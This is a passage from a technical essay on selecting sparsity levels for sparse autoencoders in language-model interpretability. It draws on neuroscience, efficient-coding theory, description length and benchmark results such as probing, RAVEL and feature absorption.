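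However, the bend in $c_{\text{dec}}$ and the peak in probing coincide on two different models, and there would be no reason to expect this if L0 were only a matter of taste. The most defensible position is that a given layer, dictionary width, training method and kind of text has a range of suitable L0 values, with a fairly sharp lower limit and a vague upper one. The harm from low L0 is therefore much better established than any single correct value.

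### A sweep and a stopping rule

A sweep should locate that lower edge with the layer, width, corpus and architecture held fixed, because changing any of them can shift it. JumpReLU is a sensible choice if the L0 may turn out to be high. A first pass could train dictionaries at L0 values of 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800, with three seeds each, as long as the highest value stays well below the number of dimensions. Each dictionary starts training at or above its target L0.

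For every dictionary, the researcher records the L0 measured after training, the number of alive latents, $c_{\text{dec}}$ and the reconstruction error. It is safer to compute $c_{\text{dec}}$ over alive latents only, since latents that died early may still have nearly random directions and would dilute the average. If labelled data exist for properties that matter to the project, a sparse-probing score belongs in the record as well. (Description length, another proposed criterion, can't easily choose between these dictionaries because it requires them to reconstruct about equally well.)

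The selection rule is to take the lowest L0 whose average $c_{\text{dec}}$ lies within two standard deviations, measured across seeds, of the lowest average in the sweep. On a broad floor this picks the edge next to the bend and ignores meaningless differences further along. Suppose that the standard deviation is 0.0001 and the first pass gives these made-up values:

| L0 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
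|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average $c_{\text{dec}}$ | 0.0212 | 0.0189 | 0.0172 | 0.0171 | 0.0178 |
| At most 0.0173? | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The rule selects 200, and the edge lies between 100 and 200. The next dictionaries use 140, which is near the geometric mean of the two. If their average is 0.0177, then 140 is too low and the search continues at about 170. The search can stop when the lowest accepted value is within 25% of the highest rejected one, or earlier if the probing scores of the dictionaries at those two values differ by no more than scores vary between seeds. In this example, it ends after 170, with 21 dictionaries trained.

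If even the lowest L0 in the sweep passes, the sweep should extend lower to find where L0 stops passing. If $c_{\text{dec}}$ is still falling at the highest L0, the sweep should extend higher, but only until reconstruction becomes nearly perfect. Beyond that point, $c_{\text{dec}}$ may be low only because the latents are arbitrary perpendicular axes. If probing performance peaks clearly outside the L0 range that $c_{\text{dec}}$ supports, the choice should be based on probing, because it measures something people want from the latents. If neither measure distinguishes between two L0 values, the lower one is preferable because it leaves fewer active latents to read.

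## What neuroscience and efficient coding say about a good sparsity pattern

A sweep sets the average L0, but it doesn't determine how evenly firing should be spread across latents or how much L0 should vary between tokens. Neuroscientists have debated the same questions about neurons for decades. They have measured how sparsely real neurons respond and worked out how sparse an efficient code should be.

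### Sparse in one direction only

In 2001, vision researchers tested the common assumption that lifetime sparseness can be used as a measure of population sparseness. For several biologically inspired image codes, they measured three indices of population sparseness and the kurtosis of each unit's responses across images (lifetime kurtosis). The three indices agreed closely with one another, but lifetime kurtosis was uncorrelated with them.

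Gabor-like codes, whose units respond to short edges at one position and orientation, had high lifetime kurtosis but rather low population sparseness. The codes with the highest population sparseness used principal components, the directions in which images vary most.

A likely reason is that images differ mainly in broad patterns of light and dark, so the first few principal components respond strongly to nearly every image. If 64 components typically respond with strengths of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the effective number of active units is about 14. That looks fairly sparse, but the same few components dominate for nearly every image.

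*Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates* measures this problem with the average correlation between a population's responses to different stimuli. The correlation is 0 if every stimulus activates a new random set of neurons and 1 if every stimulus produces the same pattern. Across 15 data sets from seven areas of monkey cortex, it ranged from 0.59 to 0.98. In the paper's model, differences in spontaneous activity between neurons account for much of this correlation.

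Latents have no spontaneous activity, but dense latents can have a similar effect. Suppose two dictionaries each have 16,384 latents and a mean L0 of 50, and their latents fire independently and always with the same strength. Two random tokens then share $\sum_i\rho_i^2$ active latents on average, where $\rho_i$ is the density of latent $i$. If all latents in the first dictionary have the same density, two tokens share 0.15 latents on average. If 50 latents in the second have a density of 0.5 and the rest share the other 25 activations per token, two tokens share 12.5, and the correlation between tokens is about 0.25. Computing this correlation on a real activation matrix takes little compute, and it can be used to detect reuse of latents that L0 doesn't measure.

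### How sparsely neurons respond

Published estimates of neural sparseness differ by a factor of several hundred, and much of the difference comes from how researchers define a response.

Neurons in the monkey temporal cortex that respond mainly to faces are at the dense end. Rolls and Tovee (1995), in *Sparseness of the Neuronal Representation of Stimuli*, showed monkeys 23 faces and 45 other images and computed lifetime Treves-Rolls sparseness, where a higher value means a denser code. The average was 0.65 over all the images. After they subtracted each neuron's spontaneous firing rate, the average was 0.33 over all the images and 0.60 over the faces alone.

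The subtraction matters because a constant background makes any neuron look dense. A neuron that fires at 40 spikes per second for one image in ten, and at 10 for the rest, has a value of 0.68. Subtracting the background lowers this to 0.10. Rolls and Tovee still prefer 0.65, since the neurons downstream receive the whole firing rate. A dense latent can be ambiguous in the same way. If it is always on at 10 and sometimes rises to 40, its density is 1, although the part that carries information is sparse.

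Recordings from the primary visual cortex, or V1, show much sparser responses. In *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) imaged 1,225 neurons in one awake monkey and 982 in another while showing the monkeys 2,250 natural images. They counted a response as strong if it exceeded half of that neuron's own maximum. On average, 0.49% of the first monkey's neurons and 0.42% of the second's responded strongly to an image. In the first monkey, the average neuron responded strongly to 0.49% of the images, and in the second, to 0.41%.

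These two pairs of numbers have to match, because both percentages are the share of all neuron-image pairs that exceed the same threshold, averaged over rows in one case and over columns in the other. Mean L0 has to equal the sum of the densities for the same reason. The match is therefore not evidence that population and lifetime sparseness go together, although Tang and colleagues present it that way.

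The 0.5% figure is less striking when compared with a baseline. A neuron with exponentially distributed responses would exceed half of its maximum on about 1.9% of 2,250 images, so V1 neurons are about four times as sparse by this measure. With only 68 images, the baseline would be about 11%, because the maximum grows with the number of images.

Tang and colleagues trained a decoder to identify which of 2,250 images a monkey had seen, to test how much information the strong responses carry. With all responses, the decoder was right 54% of the time for one monkey and 38% for the other. With only the strongest 0.5% of responses, it was right 28% and 21% of the time, about half as often. It reached 99% of its full performance with the strongest 40% of responses in one monkey and 30% in the other. A strict threshold can therefore make a code look very sparse even though responses below the threshold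 carry much of the information.

In the human hippocampus and nearby areas, some neurons respond to pictures of just one person out of about a hundred people and places. Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, asked what distribution of densities would produce the recorded numbers of neurons that responded to no picture, one picture, two pictures and so on. A model in which all neurons have the same density fitted very badly. For the hippocampus, a good fit came from a model with two groups, in which 7% of neurons respond to 2.6% of stimuli and the other 93% respond to 0.1%.

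By these figures, the small group produces about two thirds of all responses. A neuron in the large group has a 90% chance of staying silent through 100 pictures, so most of the population would look dead in such an experiment. The number of groups is less certain, because the data can't separate groups with similar densities, a continuous spread might fit as well, and the two-group model did worse outside the hippocampus. The fit does rule out a single typical density, and the average of about 0.3% describes neither group.

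Magyar and Collins also explain why the Treves-Rolls index gives values of 30–40% for neurons like these. If a neuron fires a few spikes for many stimuli but a strong burst for very few, the index may mostly reflect variation among the weak responses.

Recordings from three successive areas of macaque visual cortex (V1, V2 and V4), published in 2011, showed no rise in lifetime sparseness, although neurons in higher areas respond to more specific things and might be expected to be sparser. Responses were close to exponentially distributed in all three areas, which corresponds to a Treves-Rolls value of about 0.5. During a demanding visual task, the neurons also fired more than the brain's estimated energy limits allow.

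### Ferrets that became less sparse

If the visual cortex is learning a sparse code, its activity should become sparser with experience. Berkes, White and Fiser tested this in 15 ferrets between eye opening and adulthood (*No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex*). They showed the animals scenes from a film and recorded from 16 electrodes in V1. Lifetime sparseness and two measures of population sparseness all fell with age, with rank correlations between −0.65 and −0.79. In a standard sparse coding model trained on natural images, all three measures rose.

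They also compared awake and anaesthetised rats. In their model, connections between neurons make the code sparser by letting competing explanations of an image suppress one another. Anaesthesia disrupts such connections in the cortex, so it should make activity less sparse, but activity became sparser as anaesthesia deepened.

Zylberberg and DeWeese replied in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes* that sparseness can rise or fall as a sparse coding model trains. In their model, each neuron adjusts its threshold to keep a target firing rate. All three sparseness measures fell during training when the model started with high thresholds and strong inhibition, and rose when it started with lower thresholds and weaker inhibition. Both versions ended at similar levels of sparseness, with units resembling V1 cells. In Olshausen and Field's classic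 model, sparseness also rose or fell depending on the size of the initial weights.

This is a convincing answer to the ferret result, because the direction of change depends only on whether the network started above or below its final level. It doesn't explain the rat result, because the rats were adults, but part of that result may come from counting spikes in short time bins. If spike counts follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of $\lambda$ per bin, the lifetime index used by Berkes and colleagues is about $1/(1+\lambda)$. Firing rates did fall under anaesthesia, and halving the mean from 1 to 0.5 raises the index from 0.50 to 0.67 even if the neuron becomes no more selective.

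Berkes and colleagues blame much of the confusion in this field on the lack of reference values, which is also a problem for measuring dictionaries. A fall in L0 during training mostly reflects its value at the start. A good reference for the spread of L0 is the same activation matrix with each latent's column shuffled independently. Shuffling preserves every latent's density but removes any tendency of latents to fire together. With a mean L0 of 50 and equal densities, L0 in the shuffled matrix has a standard deviation of about 7. If the standard deviation in the real matrix is 25, the extra spread comes from latents that fire on the same tokens.

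### From redundancy to energy

The theory behind these experiments started with the neuroscientist Horace Barlow, who proposed that sensory systems reduce redundancy. Redundancy is the sum of the units' individual entropies minus the entropy of the whole population. If two neurons each fire half the time and always together, their individual entropies add up to 2 bits, but together they have an entropy of only 1 bit, so 1 bit is redundant.

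A code can have low redundancy without being sparse. A hundred independent on/off neurons that each fire half the time convey 100 bits, the most they can, with no redundancy. To explain why neurons fire much less than half the time, efficient coding theory must include a penalty for firing.

Levy and Baxter (1996) proved in *Energy Efficient Neural Codes* that the codes with the largest capacity are generally not the best once energy use is taken into account, and that the more energy firing uses, the lower the average firing rate should be.

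The simplest case is an on/off unit that is active with probability $p$. Resting costs 1 unit of energy and being active costs $r$ units. The entropy per unit of energy is

$$\frac{H(p)}{1+(r-1)p},\qquad H(p)=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

At the maximum, the derivative is zero, which requires

$$\ln\frac{1-p}{p}\,\bigl[1+(r-1)p\bigr]=(r-1)H(p)$$

The terms in $p\ln p$ cancel when both sides are multiplied out, and what remains is $\ln p=r\ln(1-p)$, or

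$$p=(1-p)^r$$

| Cost of active state, $r$ | Best $p$ | Bits per unit of energy at best $p$ | Bits per unit of energy at $p=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.165 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.033 | 0.049 | 0.020 |

In *Metabolically Efficient Information Processing*, Balasubramanian, Kimber and Berry derive a more general result for units with any number of states. In the best code, the information a state conveys, $-\ln p$, is proportional to the energy it uses. An active state that uses $r$ times as much energy as the resting state must therefore be rare enough to convey $r$ times as much information, which gives the same equation.

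Yang, Zhou and Zhou (2017), in *Co-emergence of multi-scale cortical activities*, put the resting energy use over 20 milliseconds at between 0.5% and 10% of the extra energy used by a spike. The best $p$ is 0.16 at the 10% figure ($r = 11$) and 0.02 at the 0.5% figure ($r = 201$), which correspond to firing rates of about 8 and 1 spikes per second.

There is some direct evidence that neurons economise in this way. *Efficient coding predicts synaptic conductance* describes experiments that changed the strength of connections between neurons in the visual pathway. Stronger connections always transmitted more information per second, but information per unit of energy was highest at the natural strength.

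Neurons with graded firing rates follow a similar rule. *Design principles for cost functions in optimal sensory coding* notes that the most informative neuron uses all its response levels equally often when energy use is not penalised, and that a penalty shifts its responses towards lower rates. For a fixed average rate, the exponential distribution has the most entropy, and the recordings from V1, V2 and V4 came close to it.

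However, *The effect of inhibition on rate code efficiency indicators* points out that the population in Levy and Baxter's analysis is noiseless, and Balasubramanian and colleagues find that noise strongly affects the best code. Maximising information per unit of energy is also the right goal only for an animal with time to spare. In Balasubramanian and colleagues' example, a cheetah chasing a gazelle needs information quickly and should accept less information per unit of energy.

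### Bits instead of energy

None of these energy demands apply to a latent. A computer uses about the same energy to multiply by zero as by five, and an SAE's sparsity penalty is zero for an inactive latent. Penalizing only active latents makes $r$ infinite and the best $p$ zero, so only the reconstruction term keeps latents active in an SAE. A density of 50/16,384 would correspond to an $r$ of about 1,900, but this number has no physical meaning.

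Each active latent lengthens the description of the code, because anyone communicating or reading it has to know which latents are active and how strongly. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) propose choosing, among SAEs with equally good reconstruction, the one whose code takes the fewest bits. They call the result an MDL-SAE, after the minimum description length principle.

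Their rough upper limit for one token is

$$\text{L0}\times(B+\log_2 M)$$

where $B$ is the number of bits for each activation strength and $\log_2 M$ the number of bits for naming one of $M$ latents. For a GPT-2 dictionary with an L0 of 65, 25,000 latents and 7 bits per strength, the limit is 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 raw activations at the same precision takes 5,376 bits.

The other extreme is a dictionary with a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, where only one entry is active at a time. Ayonrinde and colleagues give its code length as 13,993 bits, but they seem to have multiplied the two terms in the brackets. Adding them, as their formula specifies, gives about 2,006 bits. The ordinary dictionary still has the shortest code, but by a much smaller margin, part of which comes from its reconstruction errors, which the other two codes don't have.

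They also tested the idea on images of handwritten digits, using SAEs with different widths and L0 values but the same reconstruction error. The shortest code came from a dictionary of medium sparsity, whose latents looked like pen strokes. The latents of denser dictionaries looked like dots, and those of sparser ones looked like whole digits. This is a nice result, but the latents were judged by eye and the data set is very simple.

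The upper limit treats all latents as equally likely. A better code uses short names for common latents, in which case the average cost of naming the active set is the sum of the entropies of the individual latents:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{M}H(\rho_i),\qquad H(\rho)=-\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

This formula treats latents as independent. Ayonrinde and colleagues justify this by arguing that a person must be able to understand each latent without checking the others.

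The two dictionaries compared earlier, both with 16,384 latents and a mean L0 of 50, have very different costs:

| Densities | Naming the dense latents | Naming the rest | Total per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal (0.31%) | – | 490 bits | 490 bits |
| 50 latents at 0.5, the others sharing 25 activations | 50 bits | 270 bits | 320 bits |

The dictionary with dense latents needs a third fewer bits to encode which latents are active. A latent with a density of 0.5 takes 1 bit per token and supplies half an activation on average, or 2 bits per activation. A latent with a density of 0.15% takes about 11 bits per activation. Encoding strengths at 7 bits each adds 350 bits for both dictionaries, which brings the total to 670 bits for the dictionary with dense latents and 840 for the other.

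Energy-limited coding favors equal densities, whereas description length favors unequal ones. Each activation conveys 9.8 bits in the first dictionary and 6.4 in the second, so equal densities convey more for the same number of activations. Higher entropy is better when energy is limited, because entropy measures how much the code could convey for its energy. Description length penalizes entropy because the reconstruction is already fixed and any further bits are wasted. It would therefore be a mistake to cite the brain's efficiency as a reason for giving all latents the same density.

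The comparison also assumes that both dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well. If the same 50 latents were always on, no information would be needed to specify which ones were active, but they could reconstruct the activations only if the activations lay in a 50-dimensional space.

### When a sparser code takes more bits

Ayonrinde and colleagues show that splitting a dictionary's latents always lowers L0 but doesn't always reduce description length. In their example, features A and B each occur on 10% of tokens. A dictionary can have one latent for each feature, or three latents that never fire together: one for A alone, one for B alone, and one for both.

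| A and B occur together on | L0 with two latents | L0 with three | Bits with two latents | Bits with three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of tokens (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 8% of tokens | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

If features A and B are independent, a separate latent for their combination makes the code longer, even though it would lower the L0 penalty. If they nearly always occur together, the combination should have its own latent.

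Both dictionaries convey the same information about A and B, so the one whose latent entropies sum to more bits has more redundancy. In the independent case, the true entropy of the pair is 0.938 bits and the two-latent dictionary has no redundancy. When the features occur together on 8% of tokens, the true entropy is 0.680 bits and the three-latent dictionary is only 0.005 bits above it. At a fixed reconstruction, minimising the sum of the entropies therefore minimises redundancy, as Barlow proposed. His principle applies to dictionaries much better than the energy argument does.

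### Text is not a series of independent tokens

Both theories so far treat each token separately. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, object that this assumption fails for text. They read the SAE loss as a statement about probability. Minimising squared error plus a sparsity penalty is the same as finding the most probable code, given a prior belief about what codes look like. Because the penalty is a sum over tokens, that prior is a product:

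$$P(z_1,\dots,z_T)\propto\prod_{t=1}^{T}e^{-\lambda S(z_t)}$$

A product means that the latents active on one token are independent of those active on the next, and that L0 has the same distribution at every position in a text.

Activations from two language models fit neither assumption. Across texts, activation vectors vary in more dimensions at later positions, which suggests that later tokens need more latents. Up to 80% of the variance of an activation vector lies in directions spanned by the activations of the previous 500 tokens.

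Lubana and colleagues also prove that if the activations lie on a smooth surface with at least as many dimensions as the SAE has active latents, an accurate SAE must switch to different latents between some neighbouring points. A gradual change in the model's state then looks like a series of jumps from one latent to another. On the layer of Gemma 2 2B that they studied, ordinary SAE codes were more similar to the fast-changing part of the activations (a score of about 0.54) than to the slow part (about 0.36). In their own design, Temporal Feature Analysis, the part of the code predicted from earlier tokens had a similarity of 0.75 to the slow part.

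The objection is strongest for TopK, which can't use more latents on later tokens. A prior favors some patterns without ruling out others, and in BatchTopK and JumpReLU dictionaries L0 can rise with position if that fits the data better. Mean L0 at each position shows whether it does.

Persistence also shortens descriptions. In the dictionary with equal densities, if an active latent has an 80% chance of staying active on the next token, then specifying the new active set takes only about 157 bits when the previous set is known, instead of 490. A persistent latent therefore takes far fewer bits to describe than an equally dense one that fires independently on each token. For example, a latent that is on for half of all documents, and never switches within a document, has a density of 0.5 but adds almost no bits per token.

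### Which profiles this supports

The arguments from neuroscience and efficient coding all support having few latents active on each token and different latents active on different tokens. By the same arguments, a sparsity pattern is worse if a few latents account for most of the activity without varying in an informative way.

Minimising description length favours unequal densities when some features are more common than others. A frequent property such as "noun" should then have a dense latent, one that fires often, and a rare property such as chess notation should have one that fires rarely. A training rule that equalises firing would have to split the noun feature or merge the chess feature with something else. The hippocampal data are consistent with unequal densities, but brains are weak evidence about what a language model's dictionary should look like. A dense latent is worth keeping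 only if it shortens the code at the same reconstruction error.

There is also no theoretical reason for L0 to be the same on every token. A token late in a long document may need more latents than one near the start, and a marker at the beginning needs hardly any.

Theory doesn't determine the best mean L0. The energy equation needs an energy ratio that latents don't have, and description length requires someone to choose an acceptable reconstruction error. Neither theory accounts for what latents mean. The number of bits needed to identify the active latents depends only on how often each one fires, so a latent that responds to Danish text takes as many bits as an equally dense one that responds to an unintelligible mixture of topics.

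## Testing which sparsity patterns go with interpretable and faithful dictionaries

Researchers have to test a dictionary's latents directly to find out whether they mean anything. A dictionary should be interpretable, meaning that a short description of a latent predicts when it fires. It should also be faithful, meaning that its reconstructions preserve the language model's behaviour and that changing a latent changes this behaviour as expected. A dictionary can have one property without the other. For example, reconstructions from the trivial dictionary with two opposite latents per axis would leave the model's output unchanged, but short descriptions would not predict when its latents fire.

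### Four ways to score a dictionary

In automated interpretation, a language model acting as judge writes a description of a latent from passages where the latent fires, then uses the description to predict whether the latent fires on other passages. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the version used in *SAEBench*. For each latent, this version takes 12 windows of text around the strongest activations, 7 sampled in proportion to activation strength, and 10 chosen at random. The judge reads 15 of the 29 windows, with the active tokens marked, and classifies the other 14 as active or inactive. The score is the fraction of those 14 that it classifies correctly.

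Such scores need a baseline. If all 15 windows used for the description come from the 19 chosen for their activity, ten of the 14 test windows are random. A judge that always answered "inactive" would then score about 71% on a rare latent. That judge would score badly on a latent with a density of 10%, which fires somewhere in most random windows of 20 tokens, so scores are hard to compare between latents of very different densities.

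Sparse probing starts with labelled examples, such as texts labelled as French or not French. It picks the one or few latents that best separate the labels and trains a simple classifier on only those latents. High accuracy with a single latent ("top-1") means the latent tracks a property people recognise.

Loss recovered measures how well the language model predicts text when reconstructions replace its activation vectors:

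$$\frac{H_0-H_{\text{SAE}}}{H_0-H_{\text{orig}}}$$

Here $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's ordinary prediction loss, $H_{\text{SAE}}$ is the loss with reconstructions, and $H_0$ is the loss with the vectors set to zero. Zeroing a whole layer increases the loss so much that the score is usually close to 1. If the three losses are 3.0, 3.2 and 12.0, the score is 0.98, although a loss increase of 0.2 is a serious decline in a language model's performance.

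RAVEL (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models) tests whether interventions on latents can change one attribute of an entity without changing its others. For example, an intervention might try to make the model treat Paris as a city in Japan but still output French as the language spoken there. A trained mask selects which latent values to copy from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris", and the decoded result goes back into the model. The score averages how often the country changes and how often the other attributes stay the same.

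Loss recovered and RAVEL are causal tests, since they change the model's activations and observe its output. Descriptions and probes only show correlations between latents and text, and a latent could do well on both even if the model never used its direction. Researchers can separately test whether the sparsity pattern caused a good score by training dictionaries that differ only in $k$. Comparing the rare and dense latents of one dictionary doesn't isolate the effect of sparsity, because those latents differ in much more than density.

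### What happens as L0 rises

*Size Doesn't Matter* (Naihin and Stambler, 2026) varied $k$ from 10 to 160 in BatchTopK dictionaries with 65,536 latents on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B. It compared a standard version with a cosine-scored one, whose encoder output depends on the activation vector's direction but depends little on its length. A latent counted as interpretable if predictions from its description were right at least half the time on held-out text.

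| $k$ | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable latents, standard | 53% | 40% | 35% | 35% | 18% |
| Interpretable latents, cosine-scored | 50% | 44% | 33% | 30% | 22% |
| Top-1 probing accuracy, standard | 0.653 | 0.695 | 0.678 | 0.731 | 0.693 |
| Top-1 probing accuracy, cosine-scored | 0.733 | 0.782 | 0.792 | 0.816 | 0.788 |

Interpretability falls by more than half in both rows. Each percentage comes from 200 latents, so its standard error is three or four points, far too small to explain the decline. Probing accuracy is highest at $k=80$ in both versions, but the evidence for a peak is weak because another table in the paper gives 0.530 and 0.648 for what appear to be the same settings as the $k=80$ column. This discrepancy is much larger than any difference between neighbouring columns.

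*SAEBench* trained seven SAE designs at six sparsity levels, with L0 from about 20 to 640, and found that RAVEL scores generally rise with L0. At a width of 65,000 and an L0 between 40 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs did best on RAVEL. With the older designs, no combination of width and L0 did well on every test, because wider dictionaries scored worse on absorption and on removing one property without disturbing another. Matryoshka SAEs mostly avoided this trade-off, though their reconstruction was slightly worse. *SAEBench* suggests a wide Matryoshka SAE with an L0 of 50–150 as a good general choice.

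In a larger study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) also found that probes were more accurate on dictionaries with a higher L0, while dictionary width hardly mattered. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks and trained probes on Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they chose the latents whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples.

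Even the best dictionaries did not beat simple methods. For each of 113 tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues selected the method that did best on validation data. Adding SAE probes to the options changed the selection on 14 tasks and slightly lowered average test performance. So although probing scores can rank dictionaries, a high score doesn't show that a dictionary is more useful than the raw activations.

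### Why the scores disagree

Loss recovered tends to rise with L0 because each additional latent can correct part of the reconstruction error. RAVEL scores depend on L0 in a similar way. If the SAE doesn't encode Tokyo's country, the test can't copy it to Paris, and if the SAE doesn't encode the language of Paris, the vector that goes back into the model lacks that information.

The same extra latents probably make descriptions less accurate. Raising $k$ from 10 to 160 in a dictionary of 65,536 latents increases the average density from 0.015% to 0.24%. Many of the added activations are likely to be weak, and a description based on the passages that activate a latent most strongly fits weak activations less well.

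Probing with one latent works well only if the information is present and concentrated in that latent. When L0 is low, the relevant latent may not be among those selected, and when L0 is high, several latents may share the property. Probing performance would then peak at an intermediate L0, as *Sparse but Wrong* found near an L0 of 200. The main probes of Kantamneni and colleagues use 16 or 128 latents, so they lose less when a property is spread across several, which may be why their performance kept improving at higher L0.

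Someone who wants to read latents therefore has reason to choose a lower L0 than someone who wants to edit the model through them. Because the right L0 depends on the use, it cannot be chosen by averaging the scores.

### Equal L0, unequal dictionaries

Dictionaries with the same L0 can also differ substantially in probing accuracy. Naihin and Stambler trained their two versions at $k=80$ on 500 million tokens. Both explained 77% of the variance and had a loss-recovered score of 0.993, and about 20% of the latents in each were interpretable. Yet top-1 probing accuracy was 0.667 for the standard version and 0.813 for the cosine-scored one. The interpretability rates are only comparable within one experiment, since the $k=80$ dictionaries in the sweep were trained on 50 million tokens and had rates of 30–35%.

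The two dictionaries also differed in a causal test, in which Naihin and Stambler zeroed the latents most relevant to a class and divided the intended change in the output by the unintended change. With two latents zeroed, the ratio was 5.6 for the standard dictionary and 8.4 for the cosine-scored one. With 500 zeroed, the ratios were 1.4 and 21.8. The intended changes were about as large in both, but the standard dictionary caused about 18 times as much unintended change.

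The two dictionaries also distribute their activity differently over tokens. Standard encoder scores grow with the length of the activation vector, so in a BatchTopK dictionary, tokens with long vectors get a large share of the batch's activations. On one group of tokens, the standard dictionary had 328 active latents per token and the cosine-scored one had 122, although both average 80 overall. The L0 histogram is therefore worth checking, but uneven L0 can't fully explain the better probing results, because cosine scoring still improved probing by five to seven points when every token had the same limit of 80.

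### Rare, middling and dense latents

Naihin and Stambler also scored 1,000 latents from each dictionary in three frequency groups. The "global" variant of cosine scoring learns one setting for how much vector length matters across the whole dictionary, while the "per-latent" variant learns a separate setting for each latent.

| Dictionary | Low frequency | Medium frequency | High frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
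| Standard | 22.3% | 21.6% | 14.8% |
| Cosine-scored, global | 24.3% | 21.4% | 18.0% |
| Cosine-scored, per-latent | 23.5% | 19.5% | 14.3% |

High-frequency latents are the least interpretable in every dictionary, while the low and medium groups hardly differ. Few latents in the high-frequency group can be dense in the usual sense (a density of 10% or more), because a mean L0 of 80 allows at most 800 such latents. Interpretability therefore seems to start declining at densities well below 10%.

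The same pattern appears outside language. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines a model that predicts protein structures and reports a high-frequency band where almost no latent has a clear interpretation. An earlier experiment had compared stable and unstable latents of equal frequency to test whether latents that recur across training runs are more interpretable. It found no difference because the matching had placed both groups in this band. Any comparison of latents should therefore report their densities.

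Very rare latents can also be problematic. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tests whether an ordinary text embedding, a single vector that summarises a passage's meaning, predicts which latents fire in the passage. Very specific and very generic latents were harder to predict. But this test measures overlap with the embedding, not interpretability. For example, a latent for nouns is easy to describe, but an embedding is unlikely to record that a passage contains nouns.

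All of these comparisons are correlational. Dense latents may be hard to describe because they are dense, or because they represent things such as position that don't show in a few marked passages. Google DeepMind's frequency penalty comes closest to an experiment, and it removed most dense latents without clearly changing the plain average of description scores. A low description score is therefore not enough reason to call a dense latent an error.

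### Absorption

Sparsity can also make a latent less reliable even when its density looks normal. Suppose a model represents "animal" on 5% of tokens and "dog" on 1%, in perpendicular directions $a$ and $d$, each with strength 1. Every dog token is also an animal token, so the vector for a dog token is $a+d$. The obvious dictionary has one latent for each feature, and both fire on dog tokens.

Training can find a sparser solution. If the animal latent's encoder row changes from $a$ to $a-d$, its score on a dog token is $1-1=0$, so it no longer fires there. The dog latent can make up for this if its decoder direction changes from $d$ to $a+d$.

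| | Separate latents | After absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Density of the animal latent | 5% | 4% |
| Density of the dog latent | 1% | 1% |
| Contribution to mean L0 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Share of animal tokens on which the animal latent fires | 100% | 80% |

The reconstruction is still perfect and L0 is lower, so a sparsity penalty favours the second dictionary. In a TopK dictionary L0 can't fall, but absorption lets another latent fire on dog tokens, which can reduce the reconstruction error. Description length also favours absorption, because the summed entropy of the two latents falls from 0.367 to 0.323 bits per token.

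The damage grows as more specific latents absorb the general feature. If latents for cats, horses and other animals absorb it on nine tenths of all animal tokens, the animal latent misses 90% of animals and its density drops to 0.5%. A density histogram would not reveal this, because 0.5% is an ordinary density. Someone using the latent to detect mentions of animals would therefore trust it too much.

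To measure absorption, researchers use first letters, for which the right answer is always known. They train a linear classifier on the activation vectors to recognise, say, tokens that start with S, and use sparse probing to find the main latents for that letter. Then they look for tokens that the classifier gets right but the main latents miss, and check whether another active latent supplies the missing direction. In *SAEBench*, that latent must account for at least 40% of the vector's projection on the classifier's direction. (It must also have a cosine of at least 0.025 with that direction, but this requirement is weak, since even some random directions meet it.)

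The original measure in *A is for Absorption* (2024) was causal. It counted absorption only when removing the suspected latent changed the output. *SAEBench* replaced this step because it fails in later layers, where the model has already copied the letter information to another token. *A is for Absorption* found higher absorption rates in wider and sparser Gemma Scope dictionaries. Together with the derivation above, this result makes a strong case that sparsity causes absorption.

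The problem barely lowers description scores. A latent for words starting with S that ignores "short" still fits its description on nearly every test window, because few windows contain "short". This is one reason a low L0 can look better in automated interpretation than it is in use.

### Latents that disappear in a paraphrase

A latent for the topic of a sentence should stay active when the sentence is reworded. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured a latent's sensitivity, meaning how often a latent that is active on a text stays active on a paraphrase of it. They trained TopK dictionaries on layer 8 of GPT-2 with three widths and three values of $k$, using three seeds for each combination. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and people checked that they kept the meaning.

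| Setting | Average sensitivity of "rare" latents |
|---|---|
| $k=32$ | 0.645 |
| $k=64$ | 0.591 |
| $k=128$ | 0.497 |
| 3,072 latents | 0.575 |
| 6,144 latents | 0.589 |
| 12,288 latents | 0.570 |

Each row averages over the other factor. Sensitivity fell by 15 percentage points as $k$ rose from 32 to 128, but changed by only two points with width. Reconstruction improved as $k$ rose, with the error of the widest dictionaries falling from 1.35 to 0.89.

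Near ties at the cutoff between selected and rejected latents explain this result. The last selected and first rejected latents had scores within 0.01 of each other on 10% of texts at $k=32$, compared with 54% at $k=128$. When scores are this close, a small change in wording can reverse their order. Huang and colleagues sorted active latents by their distance from the cutoff and found that the closest eighth dropped out of 94% of paraphrases, while the farthest eighth dropped out of 0.6%.

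The word "rare" is misleading here because it covers densities from 0.5% to 5%. In the widest dictionary at $k=128$, about 74% of the alive latents were rarer than that and do not appear in the results. Sensitivity also fell for more common latents. Between the narrowest dictionary at $k=32$ and the widest at $k=128$, it fell from 0.650 to 0.585 for "rare" latents and from 0.683 to 0.617 for those with densities from 5% to 50%. Only the 24 latents that fire on more than half of all tokens stayed above 0.95.

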